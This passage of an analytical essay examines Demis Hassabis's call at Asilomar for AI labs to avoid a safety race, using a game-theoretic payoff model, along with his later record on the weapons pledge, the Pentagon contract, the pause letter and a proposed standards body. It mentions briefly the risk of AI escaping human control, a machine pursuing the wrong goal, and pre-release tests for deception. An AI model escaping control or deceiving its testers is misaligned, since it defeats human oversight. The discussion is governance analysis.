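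The fullest analysis of this problem came two years after Asilomar from three people at OpenAI, one of DeepMind's main rivals. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, worked out when it is rational for a company to keep up its spending on safety. Let p be the probability that A gives to B's waiting. In the example, A should wait if

p × 60 + (1 − p) × 14 > p × 70 + (1 − p) × 42.

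No value of p satisfies this, because 60 is less than 70 and 14 is less than 42. A could trust B completely and would still rush. For cooperation to hold, something in the table has to change. Askell and colleagues identify five factors that help:

- High trust: each company is more confident that the other will cooperate (a higher p).
- Shared upside: both gain more if both cooperate (raising the 60).
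- Low exposure: a company loses less if it cooperates and the other does not (raising the 14).
- Low advantage: a company gains less by exploiting the other's restraint (lowering the 70).
- Shared downside: both do worse if neither cooperates (lowering the 42).

The laboratories' beliefs about danger affect several of these at once. Suppose both come to think that an unverified system has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Waiting together is still worth 60, but rushing against a rival that waits is now worth only 50. Waiting alone is worth 10, and rushing together 30. A should now wait if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to wait, so trust has become useful.

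But if only A is convinced of the greater danger, B will still rush. A then expects 10 from waiting and 30 from rushing, so it rushes too. Askell and colleagues likewise warn that companies with different views of the risks will find it harder to cooperate. A laboratory's decision to race is therefore poor evidence that its head thinks racing is safe.

Outside pressure can also change the figures. Drug companies have good reasons to hurry too, but they have not raced to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, legal liability and customers make selling unsafe products expensive.

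Agreements within an industry have a mixed record. The American nuclear industry's own inspection body has done better than a similar scheme among chemical companies, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose penalties. This is a problem for Hassabis's suggestion if he meant an agreement among developers alone.

The example also depends on a large prize for coming first, which Askell and colleagues acknowledge may not exist. Companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's research and may face clearer rules. If coming second were worth 50 instead of 20, waiting together would be worth 75 to each laboratory, and neither would gain by rushing against a rival that waited.

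Real companies also deal with each other more than once, which makes cooperation easier than in a single round because each can build trust and punish a rival that breaks an agreement. But they can also cut too much from safety by accident, and they may not be able to tell whether a rival is keeping its promise. A three-year wait would be especially hard to police, since a company could keep improving its system in private while claiming to test it.

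### The other panelists' answers

Bostrom doubted that anyone could do much about the overall speed of AI progress, because the forces driving it were so large. He thought it more practical to ensure that whoever reached superintelligence first had a big enough lead to slow down "for a few months" during the transition. In the example, if A were more than three years ahead, it could verify its system and still be first. Waiting would be worth 100 to A and rushing 70, so A would wait even without an agreement.

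Bostrom and Hassabis imagined very different delays. A lead of a few months might cover Bostrom's pause, but Hassabis's would require a three-year lead, which hardly any developer could count on. A delay that long therefore needs an agreement that includes every developer less than three years behind the leader. The longer the verification takes, the more companies and governments have to join, and the more likely it is that one will refuse.

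Bostrom had spoken just before the panel. The slides for his talk, *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem* (2017), quote Lee Sedol's confident predictions that he would beat AlphaGo, followed by his shock at losing. Hassabis's program thus served as a warning about how quickly AI can overtake people who feel secure.

If Musk was right about a transition lasting days, developers would have no time to negotiate once it began. They would need an agreement, and a way to verify their systems, before anyone reached human-level AI. Askell and colleagues add that very rapid progress makes the contest more like a single round, with little chance to build trust or punish cheating.

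The Trustless Computing Association also prints a remark in favour of government regulation without naming the speaker, who is almost certainly Musk because he mentions dealing with car regulators "all the time". The speaker called regulators "a bit of a buzz kill" but thought AI was a public risk, like aircraft, drugs and food, and would have to be regulated. He said regulation would help with the race, because a regulator could penalise a company that rushed.

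Musk also proposed making AI available to anyone, because he feared that a small group with sole control could become dictators. That might make it harder to get developers to wait, because many more people would have to agree if many could build or modify the most capable systems. Bostrom's leader with a long head start would ease the race but would also hold the concentrated power that Musk feared.

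Kurzweil asked the audience to imagine that engineers had made AI perfectly safe but the political system had become totalitarian. A safe system that did exactly what such a government wanted would still produce a terrible result. Hassabis had touched on the same problem when he asked who would set the systems' goals, but his proposal for verification would not address it even if every developer waited and every system passed.

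Russell's contribution to the conference is clearer from his own talk than from the panel. *Highlights of Beneficial AI 2017* (2017) lists the talk as "Provably Beneficial AI". His general worry, as the political scientist Allan Dafoe summarised it later that year, is the validity problem from the 2015 research priorities, in which a very capable machine has the wrong goal. A three-year check that tested a system only against its specification could miss that the goal was wrong.

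### Dafoe's use of the remark

Dafoe, then at Yale and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also attended the Asilomar meeting, and he used Hassabis's remark to argue for studying AI governance. *Governing the AI Revolution*, his slides for a 2017 workshop, quotes it under the heading "Corner-Cutting". The slides add in brackets that coordination is something "we should focus on now", and omit the explanation that safety work may hold a system back. His version in a talk in Boston that year was looser still, but all three versions mention the harmful race, safety being cut and the difficulty with governments.

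In Boston, Dafoe used the remark to support a conjecture that making an advanced AI pursue the right goals might not be very hard if its developers had enough time to test the finished system, but almost impossible if they did not. His slides put the necessary time at two years, close to Hassabis's three. If the conjecture is right, the outcome depends heavily on whether competition leaves developers that much time. It is an optimistic view of the technical problem, however, and Dafoe presented it only as plausible.

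Dafoe later joined Hassabis's company. Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe* lists him as Director of Frontier Safety and Governance at Google DeepMind, and in his *Select Recorded Talks* he describes overseeing its tests for dangerous capabilities and its AI policy work. He still thought competition could leave people little choice. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he answered an old saying that technology merely opens a door by saying that military and economic competition "forces us through".

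## What he did and said afterwards

Since the conferences, Hassabis has had several chances to act on the positions he took there. Google, his employer, made many of the decisions that followed, so its actions need to be distinguished from his own.

### The safety board and the talks with Google

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Larry Page agreed to a "safety council" that included Musk, according to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026). Musk had tried to prevent the sale. During a party in Los Angeles, he had spent an hour in an upstairs closet on a Skype call, telling Hassabis that Page should not control the future of AI.

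The board met only once, at SpaceX in August 2015, seven months after the Puerto Rico conference. Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended. Musk concluded that it was "basically bullshit". That December he helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and Hoffman was an early backer.

Hassabis felt betrayed, according to Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of him, *The Infinity Machine*, which a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong quotes at length. In Mallaby's telling, Hassabis had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith, and they exploited what they learned there "to double-cross him".

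This passage gives Hassabis's view, though Mallaby also interviewed critics and rivals, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*. Musk had objected to Google's control of DeepMind since before the sale, so he had a motive to start a rival regardless of what he heard at SpaceX. Either way, the board was unlikely to work once one of its members wanted to compete with the company it was supposed to oversee.

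When Hassabis warned at Asilomar of a harmful race, OpenAI was 13 months old. He had already experienced what he described, and one of the people he blamed for it was on the panel.

Mallaby also reports that Hassabis had hoped to avoid a race by gathering the best researchers into a single team. He imagined them working in a secluded research centre, as in the Manhattan Project, until they had built a safe superintelligence. A single developer would have no rival to fear and could spend three years on verification. But everyone else would have to trust that developer, and Musk did not trust Google. Hassabis's support for Race Avoidance therefore seems sincere, but the cooperation he first had in mind was closer to a merger than to an agreement between competitors.

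DeepMind's founders also wanted protection from Google. Suleyman pressed hardest for an ethics and safety board, and for years the company negotiated for a legal structure that would give it more independent control of its research. Google ended the talks in April 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported the following month. After that, Hassabis could try to persuade Google's management but had no independent body to back him.

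These efforts are better evidence of concern than a signature, because they took years and risked a quarrel with his employer. But independence would also have given DeepMind's leaders more power, so concern may not have been the only motive. Hassabis had also weakened his position by selling DeepMind to Google. According to the reviewer, he sold because he disliked raising money and believed Google would supply the computing power he needed.

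### The weapons pledge

In 2018 Hassabis signed the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*, promising to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. Weld had complained that no particular party could violate Principle 18, on an arms race in autonomous weapons, but an individual signatory could break this pledge. Legg, Suleyman and DeepMind as an organisation also signed. Google did not, although Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, signed as an individual.

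The promise covers only lethal autonomous weapons. *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018) defines these as systems that can identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision. The definition excludes drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons. A signatory could still help an air force choose its targets, as long as a person decided whether to fire.

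Google had made two broader promises. When Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google, he obtained a pledge that the military would never use DeepMind's AI, according to Perrigo (2025), in the TIME interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. In 2018, a staff revolt made Google give up Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage (Fortune, 2026). The applications Google ruled out in its *AI Principles* that year included weapons, anything else whose main purpose or use was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violated international norms.

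Google dropped that list on 4 February 2025. The Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) reports that Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, wrote the announcement. Their post, Google's *Responsible AI*, never mentions weapons. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI and should work with companies to support national security. They replaced the list with three general aims, a commitment to international law and human rights, and a promise to assess whether the benefits of each project "substantially outweigh potential risks".

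Hassabis defended the change in two interviews. He told Axios, in *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), that large language models were now widely available, when once only a few companies had them. He also told TIME that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted. He wanted Google's specialised work for governments to be in fields such as cyber defence and biosecurity, where he thought the company had a moral duty to help. When Perrigo asked whether he had compromised in order to build AGI, he said he did not think so.

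The argument from availability holds for technology that anyone can download, since an army could use it whether or not Google sold it. It is weaker for Google's best models, which Hassabis himself thought somewhat better than the downloadable ones. The argument from danger is harder to dismiss, but every side in an arms race can make it, which is the weakness Weld had found in Principle 18.

Hassabis also told TIME that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the fundamental rule had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh harms. This does not match the 2018 text, in which Google applied that test to technologies likely to cause overall harm and listed weapons separately, with no test attached. Until 2025 the company ruled out such weapons however great the benefit, and afterwards it could consider them case by case.

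Critics focused more on the apparent hypocrisy. In February 2025, a Business Standard columnist found it troubling that "Hassabis, of all people" had put his name to the change after signing the pledge. The columnist also quoted William Fitzgerald, a former member of Google's policy team, who said the company had been under intense pressure for years to win military contracts. If he is right, the dangerous state of the world may have been only part of the reason for the change.

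Yet the 2018 pledge and the 2025 post do not strictly conflict, because the pledge covers weapons that kill without a human decision, while the list Google abandoned covered weapons in general. Google could sell AI for weapons under human control without DeepMind breaking its pledge. The two texts are still in tension. The signatories of the pledge had called for stronger norms against autonomous weapons and asked technology companies to join them, and in 2025 Hassabis helped remove a norm of that kind from his own company.

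A contract in April 2026 brought the two much closer to conflict. The Next Web reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini, the family of models DeepMind develops, on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". More than 580 employees had urged Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse. According to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed': Google DeepMind Scientists Revolt Over Secret Pentagon Deal*, the contract bars autonomous weapons without human oversight but gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Legal experts cited in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* thought the safety clauses were not binding.

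If they are right, DeepMind can no longer guarantee that its models will stay out of the weapons it promised never to support. That is a serious loss of control, but it does not show that the Pentagon has used Gemini in such a weapon. Google had also shown some restraint. The Next Web reports that in February 2026, after an internal ethics review, Google left a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms.

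Google signed the contract, but Hassabis's part in it is less clear. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who resigned over the deal, says he sent Hassabis proposed limits for the contract, but they went to policy staff and had no effect. Writing as turntrout, he argued that the only honest choices for those who signed the pledge were to explain themselves, renounce it or quit.

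Turner's challenge is fair, because Hassabis made the pledge in his own name as well as his company's. But Turner tells one side of the story, and someone in Hassabis's position might have argued against the contract privately or stayed to limit its use. Dean left Google in August. Turner praised him for honouring the pledge, but conceded that no public information linked his departure to the Pentagon.

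Other staff objected to far more than autonomous weapons. Biddle (2026) interviewed one of them, Sofia Liguori, in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She had joined in 2023 to work on electricity grids and resigned in October 2026 over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. She told colleagues that racing to deploy AI agents would be "a net evil". Following a strict reading of the 2018 pledge would not resolve her objection.

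### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In November 2022 Hassabis told TIME that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things". He compared some people in his field to experimenters who did not realise they were holding dangerous material. A few weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT. The LessWrong reviewer of Mallaby's book says OpenAI hurried because of a false rumour that Anthropic, a rival AI company, was about to release something similar.

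In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Musk signed it and Hassabis did not. About five months after ChatGPT's release, and so within weeks of the letter, Hassabis told Mallaby that "this is wartime" and that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn".

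At the end of May he did sign a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Its signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the encyclopedia article *Demis Hassabis*, he thought a pause in AI development would be very hard to enforce worldwide and that AI's potential benefits made it worth continuing.

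In the TIME interview two years later, he gave his clearest explanation of why he took extinction seriously. He pointed out that winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, disagreed about whether AI would escape human control. He concluded that nobody knew enough to quantify the risk, but he still considered it significant and wanted researchers to deal with it in advance. Someone with this view can call preventing extinction a global priority without thinking extinction is likely.

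The statement Hassabis signed is blunter than anything he signed at the conferences, but it didn't commit its signatories to any specific action. The pause letter, which he didn't sign, would have required him to stop part of DeepMind's work while the company was trying to catch up with OpenAI.

His refusal is consistent with his 2017 suggestion of waiting for verification. That suggestion depended on an agreement, and in 2023 there was none, so DeepMind might have had to wait alone. He could also have thought that GPT-4 was too far from AGI for a delay to help much, and that developers should wait until the final steps to slow down.

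But it does expose a weakness in the suggestion. If a six-month pause was too hard to enforce, a three-year wait would be harder. FLI was also seeking the kind of agreement he had recommended, and as the head of a leading laboratory, he could have made it more likely by offering to pause if the others did. Declining to sign is consistent with thinking that coordination was desirable but out of reach, but it is hard to reconcile with making coordination his first priority that spring.

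### Racing and international rules

At an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Hassabis told Axios (2025) that the more AI became a race, the harder it would be to keep safe. He said that rules would work only if most nations agreed to them, and that agreement was becoming more difficult. Ten days earlier, he and Manyika had published their post on "global competition" for leadership in AI.

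The two positions are compatible if the leading country uses its lead to be careful, as Bostrom hoped at Asilomar. But a government told that democracies must lead may just conclude that it should go faster.

Later that year he told TIME that he lost sleep over the lack of international standards and of cooperation between countries, companies and researchers "as we get towards the final steps of AGI", which he thought might be five to ten years away. In the same interview he doubted that people would act together quickly enough to do anything meaningful about climate change, and expected new technology to solve it instead. AI safety, as he describes it, has no such alternative because the technology is the source of the danger, and his plan requires the sort of collective action in which he otherwise has little faith.

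By 2026 he expected AGI sooner. In an interview that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published in June, he said that DeepMind's plan had broadly gone "unbelievably well". In July he wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AGI was "probably only a few short years away". In his 2015 essay, he had taken comfort that researchers would have a generation to work out the safety questions. He now wrote that developers could deal with the technical risks only if they gave themselves enough time, and that "we aren't doing that". He blamed an intense commercial and geopolitical race.

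His remedy was an American standards body, which he modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates stockbrokers under government oversight. It would work as follows:

- The body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as "frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer made it freely available.
- Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception.
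- Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.
- If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

This supplies much of what was missing from his remarks at Asilomar, including an inspector, a rough description of the tests and a penalty for refusing them. The penalty matters most, because a laboratory that rushes would lose access to a huge market and so gain less by exploiting a rival's restraint. He had also begun to seek support, telling Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he had briefed the Trump administration, other laboratory heads and European officials, and wanted the body running before the end of the year.

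In other respects the proposal is weaker than the one he floated in 2017. The period is thirty days rather than three years. The tests come before release, so a laboratory could still use an untested model for its own research, including research on building the next one. Hassabis wrote that people would need robust safeguards to control self-improving systems, the subject of Principle 22, but a check before release might come too late for such systems. He did not specify what evidence would trigger a slowdown or who would decide. Laboratories would also pay for most of the body and help to design its first tests, although he wanted it to have a board with an independent majority and to develop independent tests later.

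The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had by then moved much further. In a 2025 statement it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support. This would require developers to stop until they could show that continuing was safe. Hassabis favored eventually requiring developers to prove that a model was safe before releasing it, but he would let development continue unless someone made the case for slowing it down.

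The LessWrong reviewer rejects the common argument that such efforts are hopeless because competition with China makes restraint among American companies almost impossible. He points out that countries more hostile to each other have reached agreements on nuclear weapons, and that Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to Mallaby's own evidence, started the race for reasons unrelated to China. That history supports Hassabis's case for an agreement, but it also suggests that rivalry between companies could defeat one even if governments cooperated.

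Hassabis would soon have less power to hold a laboratory back. Less than four weeks after he published the essay, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) described him as Google DeepMind's outgoing chief executive. Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) reported that delayed models, departures and a bitter internal fight over defence contracts had left some employees wondering whether Google had lost its way in the AI race.
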